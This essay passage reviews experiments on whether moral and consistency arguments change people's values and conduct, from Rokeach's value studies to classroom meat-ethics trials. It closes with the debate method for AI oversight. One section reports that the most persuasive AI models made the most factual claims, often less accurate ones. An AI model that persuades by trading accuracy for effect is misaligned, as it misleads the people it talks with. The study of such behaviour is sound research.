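The most ambitious test of consistency began at Michigan State University in 1966. The psychologist Milton Rokeach wanted to show people inconsistencies that already existed in their beliefs, which is close to internal critique in the strict sense. Most other psychologists who studied attitude change gave people new information that clashed with their beliefs, or got them to act against their beliefs.

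McLellan (1974), in *Feedback of Information as a Determinant of Value Change*, describes the procedure:

1. Each student ranked 18 values, such as freedom, equality, wisdom and pleasure, in order of importance.
2. The experimenter showed them the average ranking at their university, which put freedom first and equality eleventh. He said this suggested that students cared far more about their own freedom than about other people's.
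3. The students said whether they sympathized with the civil rights movement.
4. The experimenter showed them that opponents of civil rights ranked freedom high and equality very low, while activists ranked equality even above freedom. He suggested that the opponents were indifferent to other people's freedom.
5. The students compared their own rankings with these and said whether they were satisfied with them.

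A control group only ranked the values. Rokeach tested both groups again after three weeks, three to five months, and fifteen to seventeen months. The students who had been through the procedure generally ranked freedom and equality higher than before, while the control group showed no similar change. At the two later tests, the first group's racial attitudes had also moved further toward equality than the control group's. When the NAACP, a civil rights organization, invited students to join, those who had been through the procedure accepted significantly more often than the control group. Few experiments on moral persuasion have found effects on behavior so long after a single session.

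A student could also have removed the inconsistency by caring less about his own freedom. According to Rokeach, students did not do this because people revise their values to fit their picture of themselves, and these students thought of themselves as fair-minded. On this theory, self-image determines which belief a person gives up when logic would allow giving up either.

McLellan tested which parts of the procedure mattered. He randomly assigned about 300 students to the full session, to one of three incomplete versions, or to a control group. The table shows how many places higher each treatment group ranked each value than the control group did four weeks later.

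| Version | Equality | Freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Full session | 1.87 | 0.88 |
| Students did not rank their own values | 0.82 | 1.42 |
| Students had to interpret the figures themselves | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Students saw no figures about other students | 0.28 | −0.20 |

None of the differences in the last two rows is statistically significant. The last row matters most, because those students heard much the same criticism of their own rankings, and this near-equivalent of a consistency argument alone had no detectable effect. That also makes it less likely that students in the full session were just telling the experimenter what he wanted to hear. McLellan thinks the figures about other students convinced those in the full session that a low ranking for equality reflected something real about a person. They may also have disliked learning that they resembled people who opposed civil rights. They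 were not simply copying the average student, who ranked equality tenth in McLellan's data. On either explanation, the argument depended on a fact about other people that the students did not already know.

The method has also failed. McLellan describes how a researcher named Waddell tried to make Black students at a Southern university more militant by suggesting that people who ranked "a world at peace" first cared too little about the oppression of Black people. The students' rankings differed from those of a control group immediately afterward, but not three or six weeks later. McLellan suspects that the students had never thought of themselves as opposed to peace, so they saw no inconsistency. This is plausible, but such explanations are easy to come up with after an experiment fails.

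The US Army had no more success with new infantry officers. Pleban, Dyer and colleagues (1983), in *Self-Confrontation as a Means of Changing the Values and Behavior*, identified 178 officers who gave low ratings to national security, physical fitness or a sense of accomplishment. They sent about half of them a letter saying that their fellow students and successful senior officers rated that value higher than they did. By the end of the fourteen-week course, ratings had risen by about one point on a seven-point scale in both groups, so the letter made no difference. A letter about a value such as fitness is a weak test of a method designed for racial equality, but the result suggests that the method does not work for every value.

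If Rokeach is right about self-image, his procedure would have worked only on slaveholders who saw themselves as believers in equality, and Calhoun and Stephens did not see themselves that way.

### Practicing what one preaches

Other psychologists have used people's hypocrisy to change their behavior. In a typical experiment, participants publicly recommend a good practice and then recall occasions when they failed to follow it. Jeff Stone and colleagues tried this with 72 American college students in *Inducing Hypocrisy as a Means of Encouraging Young Adults to Use Condoms* (1994). Of the students who recorded a speech in favor of condoms and recalled times they had not used them, 83 percent bought condoms afterward. In the groups that did only one of these things, or neither, 33 to 50 percent bought them. Each group had only 18 students, so these percentages are rough.

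In induced-hypocrisy studies, people speak in favor of a behavior and then recall times they failed to do it. Priolo, Pelt and colleagues (2019), in *Three Decades of Research on Induced Hypocrisy*, combined 38 of these studies, nine of them unpublished, and found that the procedure increased both good intentions and the behavior itself. Recalling the lapses alone seemed able to produce some change. Too few studies had measured discomfort to show whether people changed because they felt bad about the inconsistency, as the usual theory says. *Social Norm Deviation as a Process Underlying the Induced-Hypocrisy Effect* proposes instead that people react to having departed from a social norm. If so, the effect depends on other people's expectations as well as the person's own beliefs.

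The students in these experiments already thought people should use condoms, so the procedure did not try to change their standard. Britain before the 1780s was similar, in that many people thought slavery was wrong and did nothing about it. The procedure might have persuaded one of them to give up sugar, but a convinced defender of slavery would have had nothing to feel hypocritical about.

### Blaming Muslims for terrorism

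After attacks by Muslim extremists, many people blame Muslims in general, although they would not blame themselves for a massacre by someone of their own religion or race. In *Interventions Highlighting Hypocrisy Reduce Collective Blame of Muslims*, Bruneau, Kteily and Falk (2018) compared several ways of reducing hostility toward Muslims in an "interventions tournament." Many failed, and the one that worked drew attention to this hypocrisy.

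Bruneau, Kteily and Urbiola (2020), in *A collective blame hypocrisy intervention enduringly reduces hostility towards Muslims*, then tested this intervention over a longer period. Cosmos' *A better way to play the blame game* reports that more than 600 people in Spain took part. The exercise, which took about a minute, asked people how far their own group was to blame for violence by individual members, then asked the same about Muslims. Compared with a control group, people who did the exercise blamed Muslims less and were less hostile to them, and the differences remained a month and a year later. A second study by the same researchers also found a benefit.

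This is the best experimental evidence that a consistency argument can reduce prejudice for a long time. The effect was strongest in people who scored high on a measure of how much they value consistency, as we would expect if the inconsistency itself caused the reduction. A general increase in sympathy for Muslims would not obviously produce that pattern.

Participants could have been just as consistent by accepting collective blame for their own group. Bruneau told Emily Reynolds, who reported on the study for the British Psychological Society, that blaming Muslims less was "a very easy way to resolve it." It was easy because they gave up nothing and could go on thinking well of themselves.

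*Partisan Animosity as Blame* raises the possibility that the exercise made people question their right to blame anyone. They may then have kept their hostility to themselves without losing it. The one-year result makes this less likely, since people would still have to be holding back a year after a one-minute exercise, but it does not rule it out.

### Cases against principles

Zachary Horne, Derek Powell and John Hummel tested whether one example could weaken belief in a general principle in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision* (2015). As Kumar and May describe it, participants tended to agree strongly that in matters of life and death one should "always take whatever means necessary to save the most lives." They then read about a surgeon who could save five patients by killing one person for his organs. Nearly everyone thinks this would be wrong, and participants became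 less confident in the principle. The change was still present several hours later, when the researchers stopped tracking it.

Participants were right to see a conflict, and most philosophers would say they resolved it sensibly. They kept their verdict about the case and weakened the principle, but a slaveholding planter could weaken his belief in a right to liberty in the same way. The experiment shows that people adjust conflicting beliefs to make them consistent, and that the result depends on which belief they held more firmly.

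Experiments that vary the order of two moral dilemmas support the same conclusion. In one dilemma, a person diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In the other, she stops it by pushing a man into its path. Most people accept the first action and reject the second. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2012) found that people who read about pushing the man first were more likely to rate the two actions alike. Those readers rated diverting the trolley about half a point worse, on a seven-point scale, than people who read about diverting it first.

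Kumar and Campbell take this as a sign of consistency reasoning. Rehren and Blunden reply that half a point is less than a tenth of the scale, while ending support for slavery required people to move from one side to the other. They also mention other explanations for the shift, such as people learning more from one case than from the other. The finding also raises a problem if Kumar and Campbell are right about the mechanism, because the same person would judge the trolley differently depending on which story she read first, and a method of correcting moral errors should not depend on reading order.

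### Reasons, donations and the conduct of ethicists

People seldom change a decision after reading reasons against it. In *Reasons Probably Won't Change Your Mind* (2018), Matthew Stanley and colleagues asked people to choose between two options in a moral dilemma and then gave them reasons for one or both. People who saw only opposing reasons switched more often than people who saw only supporting ones, but the difference was consistently small, and most people in every group kept their first choice. They also rated the reasons for their own choice as better.

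Rehren and Blunden cite a review in which most experiments that encouraged or hindered reflection found no significant effect on moral judgment. Nearly 80 percent of the studies in that review used dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others, so they provide little evidence about prejudice or inequality.

Arguments have been somewhat more effective at raising money. Kumar and May describe several experiments, from different laboratories, in which people who read a philosophical argument for helping the global poor pledged slightly more to charity than people who read nothing or something irrelevant. Schwitzgebel and Cushman held a contest in 2020 to find the most effective argument. The winning argument, by the philosophers Peter Singer and Matthew Lindauer, raised the average pledge from about $2.60 to about $4 of a possible $10 bonus.

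Readers of the winning argument learned that a cheap treatment prevents the disease trachoma from blinding children, and that a $25 donation can be enough to save someone's sight. They were then asked how much they would pay to save their own child's sight. The argument was that most would pay at least a thousand times as much, and that a poor child's suffering must matter more than a thousandth as much as their own child's. This is a strong consistency argument, but readers were also given new facts and asked to imagine their child going blind, so its success does not show whether the appeal to consistency, the facts or the imagined scene moved them. Participants pledged part of a bonus that only a few of them would receive, which is easier than giving up money one already has.

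If arguments had large and lasting effects on conduct, we would expect to see them in people who study ethics for a living. Kumar and May review research by Schwitzgebel and others, which found that ethics professors ate less meat than comparable people but were no more likely to vote, return library books, answer students' emails or give to charity. Kumar and May reply that ethicists mostly study questions of public policy, and that skilled arguers may also be skilled at making excuses. Both points are fair, though the second gives little reason to expect argument to improve conduct. *The Behavioral Impact of Moral Appeals* (2026), a meta-analysis of messages that invoke moral obligations, likewise describes the evidence as mixed on whether such appeals change behavior.

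### Stories on the doorstep

The best evidence about sympathy comes from experiments on canvassing, though an earlier study of the method was discredited. In 2014 the journal *Science* published a study in which a short talk with a gay canvasser supposedly made voters support same-sex marriage for months. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tried to build on it and, with Peter Aronow, found that the data looked fabricated. *Science* retracted the study in 2015.

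*Durably Reducing Transphobia* (Broockman and Kalla, 2016) reports an experiment in Miami in which canvassers spoke with 501 voters at their doors. They talked with some voters for about ten minutes about prejudice against transgender people, and with the others about recycling. They asked the first group to recall a time when someone had judged them for being different, and to compare it with what transgender people go through. Three months later, this group still felt more warmly toward transgender people than the recycling group did. The difference was larger than the average change in Americans' feelings toward gay people between 1998 and 2012.

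In *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (2020), Kalla and Broockman reported three more experiments, with 230 canvassers and 6,869 voters. In one, about unauthorized immigrants, some voters heard only arguments. Others heard the same arguments but also exchanged personal stories with a canvasser who listened without judging. The arguments alone had no detectable effect. The version with stories reduced hostile attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations for at least four months, enough to move a typical voter from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. The Miami result therefore seems to have been unusually large.

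In *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?*, Kalla and Broockman later tested the storytelling strategies separately. They found good evidence that hearing about the experiences of people in the other group reduces voters' prejudice, but little evidence that asking voters to recall a similar experience of their own does. Asking voters to recall their own experience is the closest these conversations came to a consistency argument, since it invites them to object when others are treated in a way they resented themselves.

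These results favor sympathy over argument, with some qualifications. The successful conversations also included arguments, so the experiment on immigration does not show that stories alone would have been enough. A story about an immigrant's life also contains facts the listener may not have known. The voters were talking to a stranger who had come to change their minds, whereas Kumar and May expect arguments to work mainly between people who trust each other.

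### Arguing with AI systems

AI systems let researchers test arguments on far more people, and in real conversations. In 2023 Sebastian Krügel and colleagues gave participants ChatGPT's advice on trolley dilemmas, which was sometimes for sacrificing one person and sometimes against it. Participants' judgments tended to follow whichever advice they read, though most said they would have given the same answer without it.

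Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate social and political questions online with either a person or OpenAI's GPT-4. When GPT-4 had a few facts about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, it was more persuasive than a human debater in 64 percent of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive. Without those facts, it was about as persuasive as a person. The researchers measured opinions right after the debate.

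In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. When they followed up with some participants a month after the conversation, between 36 and 42 percent of the initial persuasive effect remained. The most persuasive models made the most factual claims, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. The issues were political, and only some were moral.

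These AI systems seem to persuade people more than the written reasons in Stanley's experiments did, perhaps because they can answer each person's objections. But in the debate experiments, researchers chose which side the AI systems argued. A method that can move people in either direction does not necessarily correct their errors. If most of the effect comes from factual claims, some of them false, we also learn little about internal critique from it.

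### Size and persistence

The experiments use different scales, so their effects cannot be ranked precisely.

| Experiment | Main driver | Result | Latest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemma order | Consistency | Half a point on a seven-point scale | Same session |
| Single counterexample | Consistency | Less confidence in a principle | Several hours |
| McLellan, full session | Consistency and peer information | Equality up 1.87 places out of 18 | 4 weeks |
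| Rokeach | Consistency and peer information | Values, racial attitudes and joining the NAACP | More than a year |
| Bruneau and colleagues | Consistency | Less blame and hostility | 1 year |
| Charity contest | Argument, facts and sympathy | About $1.40 more out of $10 | Same session |
| Canvassing without stories | Argument | No detectable effect | Not applicable |
| Canvassing with stories | Sympathy, with argument | 0.08 standard deviations | At least 4 months |
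| AI conversations in Britain | Argument and facts | About two-fifths of the initial effect remained | 1 month |

Consistency arguments produced the two longest-lasting results in the table, which counts against the common view that only feelings produce lasting change in people. But the canvassing evidence is more reliable, because it comes from several large experiments on ordinary voters and because the researchers compared conversations that differed only in the stories. Rokeach's procedure had mixed results when other researchers used it, and the same small group of researchers ran both Spanish studies.

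In the successful consistency experiments, participants could become consistent without giving anything up, and the change flattered them. Students who thought of themselves as fair-minded ranked equality higher, and Spaniards who did not want to be hypocrites stopped blaming people they had no particular reason to blame.

### People who profit

A slaveholder who accepted the argument against slavery would have lost most of his property. Participants in these experiments faced no comparable loss, and the few experiments that involved real interests had discouraging results. Robert Homant sent messages to voters before a referendum on a graduated income tax, which would have changed what many of them paid. Some messages connected the tax with a value the voter considered important, and others with one the voter considered unimportant. Among the 163 voters whose answers he could use, neither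 kind of message had a detectable effect compared with no message.

Profit also gives people a reason to avoid the argument. Students have to sit through an experiment, and online participants get paid to finish it, but a planter could stop reading the pamphlet and keep company with other planters. Even Kalla and Broockman could study only people who opened the door. The people around a participant usually don't mind if he becomes a little less prejudiced, whereas a planter who freed his slaves would have antagonized his neighbors.

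But laboratory experiments may understate the effect arguments can have. Experimenters usually make an argument once, to people who have no reason to trust them, while the Quakers argued with one another for generations.

In a series of experiments in the 1990s, Daniel Batson and colleagues asked students to assign two tasks, one to themselves and one to another participant. One task offered a chance to win raffle tickets, and the other was dull. Most students thought that flipping a coin was the fairest way to decide. Among those who flipped it, about nine in ten still gave themselves the better task, when chance would have produced about half. In a later experiment, students who had been reminded about fairness and sat facing a mirror divided the tasks fairly after flipping the coin. So making people look at themselves could overcome their self-interest, at least when only a few raffle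 tickets were at stake.

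## Whether arguments about animals change what people do

Meat eaters have more to lose from a moral argument than students sharing out raffle tickets, because most would have to give up something they enjoy several times a week. The argument against factory farming, the raising of large numbers of animals in close confinement, has been well known since Peter Singer published *Animal Liberation* in 1975. Most people already accept its starting point. In a 2015 Gallup poll, 94 percent of Americans said that animals deserve at least some protection from harm and exploitation. Researchers can also track what people buy while the dispute is going on, which they can't do for slavery.

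Animals cannot organize a boycott, so the contention that Anderson considers necessary has to come from humans. An archived report by Animal Charity Evaluators compares animal advocates with the British abolitionists before 1807, who also had to rouse public concern for victims most people never saw. The comparison is imperfect because enslaved people also resisted slavery themselves, by running away, revolting and writing memoirs.

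People still disagree about whether factory farming is wrong, so ending it would not yet count as a moral reform. Studies of what people eat can show whether the argument against factory farming influences them, but not whether it is sound.

### From dogs to pigs

Kumar and May give a consistency argument that starts from what people think about pets. It has three premises:

1. It would be wrong to support a system that treated dogs cruelly.
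2. Factory farms treat pigs in ways that would be cruel to dogs.
3. No difference between dogs and pigs makes it acceptable to treat pigs this way.

If all three are true, it is wrong to buy pork from factory farms. Kumar and May defend the third premise by pointing out that pigs seem as cognitively sophisticated as dogs and as capable of feeling pain.

One objection to the first premise is that a single shopper buys too little to affect how many animals a farm raises. The usual reply is that each customer who stops buying a chicken spares one chicken on average. If a shop orders chickens in crates of 25, most of these customers change nothing, but about one in 25 causes the shop to order one crate fewer. The reply assumes that orders respond to sales in this way, which a shopper cannot easily check.

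The second premise is a factual claim. Many American farms keep pregnant sows in crates too narrow to turn around in. Farmers defend the crates as a way to stop sows from injuring one another. The premise does not apply to all meat. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) note that American pigs and chickens are overwhelmingly factory farmed, while cattle spend their early lives on grass and lambs are usually not factory farmed. The argument is not a strictly internal critique for someone who knows none of this.

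Most philosophical objections are to the third premise. People's special relationship with dogs may explain why an owner owes more to her own dog than to a pig, but not why cruelty to a stray would be wrong. The economist Bryan Caplan, debating the philosopher Michael Huemer on Econlib, argues that suffering matters much more in intelligent beings than in less intelligent ones. Huemer replies that this would permit people to torture humans with severe intellectual disabilities for fun. Voois's philosophy thesis discusses the philosopher Hsiao's objection that animals have no moral standing because they are incapable of rational agency.

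Neither intelligence nor rational agency separates pigs from dogs, however. Someone who relies on them to defend pork has to find another reason to condemn cruelty to dogs, or conclude that it matters little too. Accepting that conclusion would be consistent, just as a planter could be consistent by denying that all men have a right to liberty, but few meat eaters seem willing to accept it. Schwitzgebel and colleagues report wide but not complete agreement among philosophers who write on the subject that a typical North American would do better to eat less factory-farmed meat.

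### What ethics professors eat

Eating meat was the main exception to the finding that ethicists behave no better than comparable people. In a survey published in 2014, Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust asked nearly 600 American professors to rate "regularly eating the meat of mammals" on a nine-point scale from very morally bad to very morally good, and later asked them what they ate.

| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
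|---|---|---|---|
| Rated eating mammals as bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Said they ate none | 27% | 20% | 13% |
| Meals with such meat per week | 4.1 | 4.6 | 5.3 |
| Ate it at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |

Ethicists were three times as likely as professors outside philosophy to condemn eating mammals, but only slightly less likely to have eaten mammal meat at dinner the evening before. The dinner question is probably the most reliable one about conduct, because it is harder to fudge. Of the professors who claimed to eat such meat once a week, 21 percent had eaten it the evening before, but we would expect at most 14 percent if their claims were accurate.

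Belief and conduct were clearly related in this survey, although pessimists about moral argument often cite it. Among ethicists who thought eating mammals was bad, 27 percent had eaten mammal meat at their last evening meal, compared with 52 percent of other ethicists. If only 19 percent of ethicists had thought it was bad, as in the group outside philosophy, and the two rates had stayed the same, about 47 percent of ethicists would have eaten it instead of 37 percent, a difference of about 10 points. The actual gap in meat eating between ethicists and the group outside philosophy was 8 points. So the survey is compatible with a moderate effect of belief on behavior, though it cannot show that the belief came first, because a professor who dislikes meat may find the argument against eating it easier to accept.

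### Two classroom trials

Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer ran a better test at the University of California, Riverside, in 2017. They divided the students in four large philosophy classes into two groups. One group read a ten-page article by the philosopher James Rachels, who argues that enjoying the taste of meat does not justify the suffering that factory farms cause. These students discussed the article for fifty minutes and could also watch a video of farm footage. The other group did similar work on giving to charity. Schwitzgebel expected no effect on what students ate, while Cokelet and Singer expected a substantial one.

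About a week later, 43 percent of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 percent of the charity group. The researchers also obtained records of 13,642 campus food purchases by 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, roughly the price of a cheeseburger, the share containing meat fell from 52 to 45 percent in the meat group and stayed at 52 percent in the charity group. The effect showed no sign of fading over several weeks. Only one student appeared to have become a vegetarian, so most of the decline came from people eating somewhat less meat.

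Another part of the trial showed no difference between the groups. Students received a $10 voucher for a campus restaurant that advertised its vegan dishes, and exactly 18 students in each group, about 10 percent, used it to buy a meal without meat. Students redeemed only a third of the vouchers, but the result still makes the decline in the receipts seem less certain. Students were also not assigned to the groups fully at random, and all the teaching assistants who led the discussions about meat were vegetarians.

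In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023) repeated the trial with 730 students and mostly nonvegetarian assistants. Half the students had to read and discuss the article, and the other half also saw the video in class. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37 to 54 percent, and the video made no detectable difference to opinion. Meat fell from 30 to 23 percent of all purchases, while it stayed at about 30 percent among 226 students who were not taking the classes. The decline was 9 points with the video and 5 points without it. The 5-point decline was barely statistically significant, and only 113 of the students who studied meat ethics had usable receipts.

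The change in opinion does not explain most of the change in purchases. After the class, students who thought eating factory-farmed meat was unethical bought meat in 20 percent of their purchases, compared with 26 percent for everyone else. If the 17 percent who changed their minds had each cut their meat purchases by those 6 points, the overall share would have fallen by about 1 point, but it fell by 7. This estimate is rough because students who had just been persuaded may have changed by more than 6 points. Still, the class may have worked largely by getting students to act on what they already believed, or by making vegetarian meals seem more normal, as the researchers suggest.

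Andrew Jalil and two colleagues found a similar effect without appealing to animal welfare. They gave economics students at Occidental College a talk of about 55 minutes on how meat affects health and the climate. According to Schwitzgebel and colleagues' summary of the first year's results, meat fell from about 58 to 54 percent of the students' meal purchases and then drifted back. In a longer follow-up published in 2023, however, Jalil's team found that the reduction lasted three years.

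### Results from 41 trials

Trials of other methods have been less successful. *Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products is an unsolved problem* (Green, Smith and Mathur, 2025) combined 41 randomized trials with about 87,000 participants in total. It included only trials that measured what people ate, rather than what they intended to eat, at least a day after the intervention began. The trials tested 112 interventions, including leaflets, documentaries, text messages and rearranged menus.

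| Interventions | Average reduction, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| All 112 | 0.07 |
| Appeals to the environment | 0.09 |
| Appeals to health | 0.08 |
| Appeals to animal welfare | 0.03 |
| All 112, corrected for publication bias | 0.01 |

The overall reduction of 0.07 is about the size of the effect canvassers had on voters' attitudes toward immigrants when they exchanged stories with them. The figure in the last row, which allows for journals' tendency to publish successes, is not statistically distinguishable from zero. When Green and colleagues added 22 weaker studies, the average rose to 0.20, which suggests that poor methods had inflated the estimates in earlier reviews.

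Trials that asked people only to cut down on red and processed meat had a larger effect (0.25), but participants may have eaten more chicken instead. That would be worse for animals if chickens suffer as much as cattle, because it takes many more chickens to produce the same amount of meat.

An average over such different methods could hide a few that work. Many of the trials were also too small to detect modest effects, as Green points out in the comments on *Meaningfully reducing meat consumption is an unsolved problem*, a summary of the research. He says that 95 of the 112 results were not statistically significant on their own, and that careful evaluations published by advocacy groups found a slight backlash on average. A newer study, *When Moral Appeals Backfire and Discourage the Adoption of Plant-Based Meat Alternatives* (2026), found that an appeal to animal welfare made people more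 willing to buy plant-based meat only if they were not very attached to meat.

The results of the classroom trials could still hold for classrooms, though few people will ever take a philosophy class. Kumar and May expect arguments to work better on a student who spends an hour discussing one with people she knows than on a stranger who is handed a leaflet.

Giving people meat substitutes has had larger effects. *Replacing meat with alternative plant-based products (RE-MAP)* describes a trial in which people received free substitutes for four weeks, along with recipes and information about the benefits of eating less meat. They had been eating about 130 grams of meat a day. By the end of the four weeks they were eating 63 grams a day less than a control group, and four weeks after the free food stopped they were still eating 39 grams less. The 115 participants were volunteers who recorded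 their own meals, so the figures may overstate how much free substitutes would reduce meat eating among the public. The effect of pledges seems to wear off sooner. In *The “Eat Less Meat” one-month challenge*, French students who promised to eat less meat did so during the month, but three months later they had cut down no more than the control group.

### How people fit their beliefs to their meals

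Psychologists use the term "meat paradox" for caring about animals while eating them. *The Meat Paradox, Omnivore's Akrasia, and Animal Ethics* describes how people can live with it by avoiding connecting the meat with the animal. Shops make this easier by selling meat without heads, hair or eyes. People also call meat eating natural, normal, necessary or nice.

They may also change their beliefs about the animal. In *Don't mind meat?* (2012), Brock Bastian and colleagues proposed that meat eaters play down the minds of the animals they eat to make eating them less uncomfortable. In *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food* (2024), Jacobs, Wang and colleagues repeated two of the three original studies with 959 American meat eaters. Each participant saw pictures of a cow and a lamb, and read that one would move to another paddock to eat grass while the other would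 go to an abattoir and end up in supermarkets. Participants then rated how far each animal had fifteen mental capacities, such as fear, joy and planning. They rated the animal going to slaughter 0.30 standard deviations lower, compared with 0.40 in the original study of 66 people.

This finding is solid but modest. Participants did not conclude that the cow felt nothing. The replication also included no vegetarians, who have no need to justify eating meat, so it cannot show that the wish to eat meat caused the difference. Bastian's third study is more direct evidence that this wish matters. People who expected to eat meat shortly afterward attributed less mind to food animals, and doing so made them feel less bad. Jacobs and colleagues did not repeat that study.

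In *When meat gets personal, animals' minds matter less*, Piazza and Loughnan (2016) asked why Westerners are outraged by dog meat but comfortable with pork, although both animals are intelligent. They found that people generally treat intelligence as a reason to give an animal moral consideration, but tend to disregard it when they eat that animal. This is a problem for Kumar and May's argument, which uses pigs' intelligence to get people to see pigs and dogs as like cases. It is also a problem for Kumar and Campbell's reliance on accurate beliefs, because eating an animal seems to influence what people believe about it.

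### Votes, laws and sales

People are more willing to vote for animal welfare laws than to buy higher-welfare products. In 2018 California's voters approved Proposition 12, which bans the sale of eggs, veal and pork from animals kept in less than a minimum space, wherever the farm is. Pork producers sued, and the Supreme Court upheld the law by five votes to four in 2023. Economists at the US Department of Agriculture found that the pork cuts covered by the law then became about 20 percent more expensive in California. In 2025 the Trump administration sued the state over its rules for eggs, and members of Congress introduced a bill to override laws of this kind.

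More ambitious proposals have lost.

| Place and year | Proposal | Voted yes |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts, 2016 | Ban sales of eggs, veal and pork from tightly confined animals | 78% |
| California, 2018 | Proposition 12 | 63% |
| Switzerland, 2022 | End factory farming within 25 years and apply the same rules to imports | 37% |
| Denver, 2024 | Close the city's slaughterhouse | 36% |
| Sonoma County, California, 2024 | Phase out large animal farms | 15% |

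Voters supported rules that changed how farms keep animals and rejected those that threatened to close farms or sharply limit the supply of meat. Swiss opponents said that the country's rules were already among the strictest in the world and that food prices would rise. In Sonoma County, voters knew some of the farmers who would have lost their businesses. Surveys are a poor guide to such votes. In a 2017 survey by the Sentience Institute, 47 percent of Americans said they supported a ban on slaughterhouses, but nearly two-thirds of voters in Denver, a liberal city, opposed closing the city's only slaughterhouse.

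Economists call the difference between how people vote and what they buy the consumer-citizen gap. It need not be hypocrisy, since a shopper who pays more for pork bears the whole cost and barely affects how farms treat pigs, while a law makes everyone pay and changes conditions for millions of animals. A less flattering guess, from an essay in Cato Unbound, is that most people avoid doing wrong only when others disapprove or the powerful forbid it.

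Governments have also acted without a referendum. The European Union banned the barest cages for laying hens from 2012. In 2021 the European Commission promised that by the end of 2023 it would propose an end to caging farm animals, but it had not done so by the end of 2025. South Korea's parliament voted 208 to 0 in January 2024 to end the trade in dog meat from 2027. By then sympathy for dogs had grown as more Koreans kept them as pets, and few people still ate dog meat, so the ban required few to change their diet. The law does not protect pigs, so it widens the difference in how the country treats the two animals.

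World meat production has risen from about 115 million tonnes in 1975, when *Animal Liberation* came out, to more than 360 million in recent years, while the population has roughly doubled. Much of the growth came in countries such as China and Brazil, where people could afford more meat as they became richer. But Americans, who have heard the book's argument for fifty years, also eat more meat per person than they did in 1975, roughly 225 pounds of red meat and poultry in 2025 by the Department of Agriculture's measure. In Gallup's polls, 6 percent of Americans called themselves vegetarians in 1999 and 4 percent in 2023. Consumption did fall in Germany, from about 60 kilograms a person in 2018 to about 53 in 2024, though health, climate and prices, as well as concern for animals, may explain the drop.

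Sales of meat substitutes have disappointed their makers. American shops sold about $1.2 billion of plant-based meat in 2024, 7 percent less than the year before, compared with about $105 billion of ordinary meat. The revenue of Beyond Meat, the best-known producer of plant-based burgers, fell from $465 million in 2021 to less than $300 million in 2025. Plant-based meat usually costs at least 50 percent more per pound than ordinary meat, but price is not the only obstacle, since Beyond's sales fell even in 2025, when ground beef passed $6 a pound for the first time. Meat grown from animal cells might taste closer to ordinary meat, but by the end of 2025 seven American states had passed permanent or temporary bans on selling it, several with the support of cattle ranchers.

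### Whether the argument has failed or is slow

The interests of consumers and farmers explain most of this pattern. Support for animals is widespread when it requires little sacrifice and shrinks as the sacrifice grows. But these interests do not explain why Californians voted for more expensive eggs and pork, or why students who had discussed Rachels's article bought less meat with their own money. These sacrifices are fairly small, but we would expect them if moral concern has some influence.

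The clearest improvement for farm animals in the United States came from pressure on companies. Advocates filmed conditions inside farms and threatened supermarkets and restaurant chains with bad publicity until hundreds of them promised to stop buying eggs from caged hens. The share of American laying hens living outside cages rose from about one in ten in 2016 to more than four in ten in 2025, partly because of state laws like California's. The advocates were acting for animals that could not protest themselves, and they needed to pressure only a few hundred executives rather than persuade millions of shoppers. According to Green, many advocacy groups have moved from leaflets to this kind of campaign.

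Arguments may have helped animals indirectly by persuading people who later became campaigners. Ingrid Newkirk, a founder of People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals, credits *Animal Liberation* with making her a vegetarian. If the book persuaded only a few thousand people, but some of them ran campaigns that changed how companies buy eggs, it would have helped hens a good deal without much changing how many eggs people eat.

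Kumar and May expect moral arguments to work slowly. They think better meat substitutes will remove the excuses people now give for ignoring the argument about animals, much as Pleasants thinks wage labor removed the excuses for slavery. History gives some support to the idea that arguments work slowly, since 119 years passed between the Germantown protest and Britain's ban on the slave trade. But a slow process should still produce some visible change, such as a rising share of vegetarians, and in the United States that share has not risen in 25 years. Someone who accepts Caplan's view of animal suffering has a simpler explanation, that people have heard the argument and sensibly ignored it because it is weak.

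An experiment could help show whether the argument for eating less meat has more effect when people have good substitutes. The volunteers who received free substitutes also received reasons to eat less meat, so nobody knows which of the two mattered. Researchers could give some people only the argument, some only the free food, some both and some neither, and track their purchases for a year or more. If Kumar and May are right, the argument should have little effect on people who have to find their own substitutes and considerably more on those who are given good ones.

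## What the record implies for correcting the values of AI overseers

If the argument about animals is sound but slow to persuade people, AI systems trained today will learn the old view from people who don't yet accept the argument. Researchers have proposed several ways to help overseers judge better than they could alone. They proposed these methods mostly for answers too complicated for a person to check, and it is less clear how the methods would help an overseer whose values are wrong.

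### How debate and amplification check a judgment

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems by having two of them argue about a question in front of a human judge. Each system states an answer, the two take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards the winner. The method depends on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

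Suppose one system gives a wrong count of the primes below a million. Its opponent asks for the count in each half of the range and says which half is wrong, then which quarter, and so on. After about twenty rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can check himself.

A debate about slavery would also narrow to a question the judge can settle, but he might have to settle it by his own values rather than by fact. For example, the question might be whether a slave could reasonably expect his freedom. On such questions, debate can only compare one of the judge's judgments with another.

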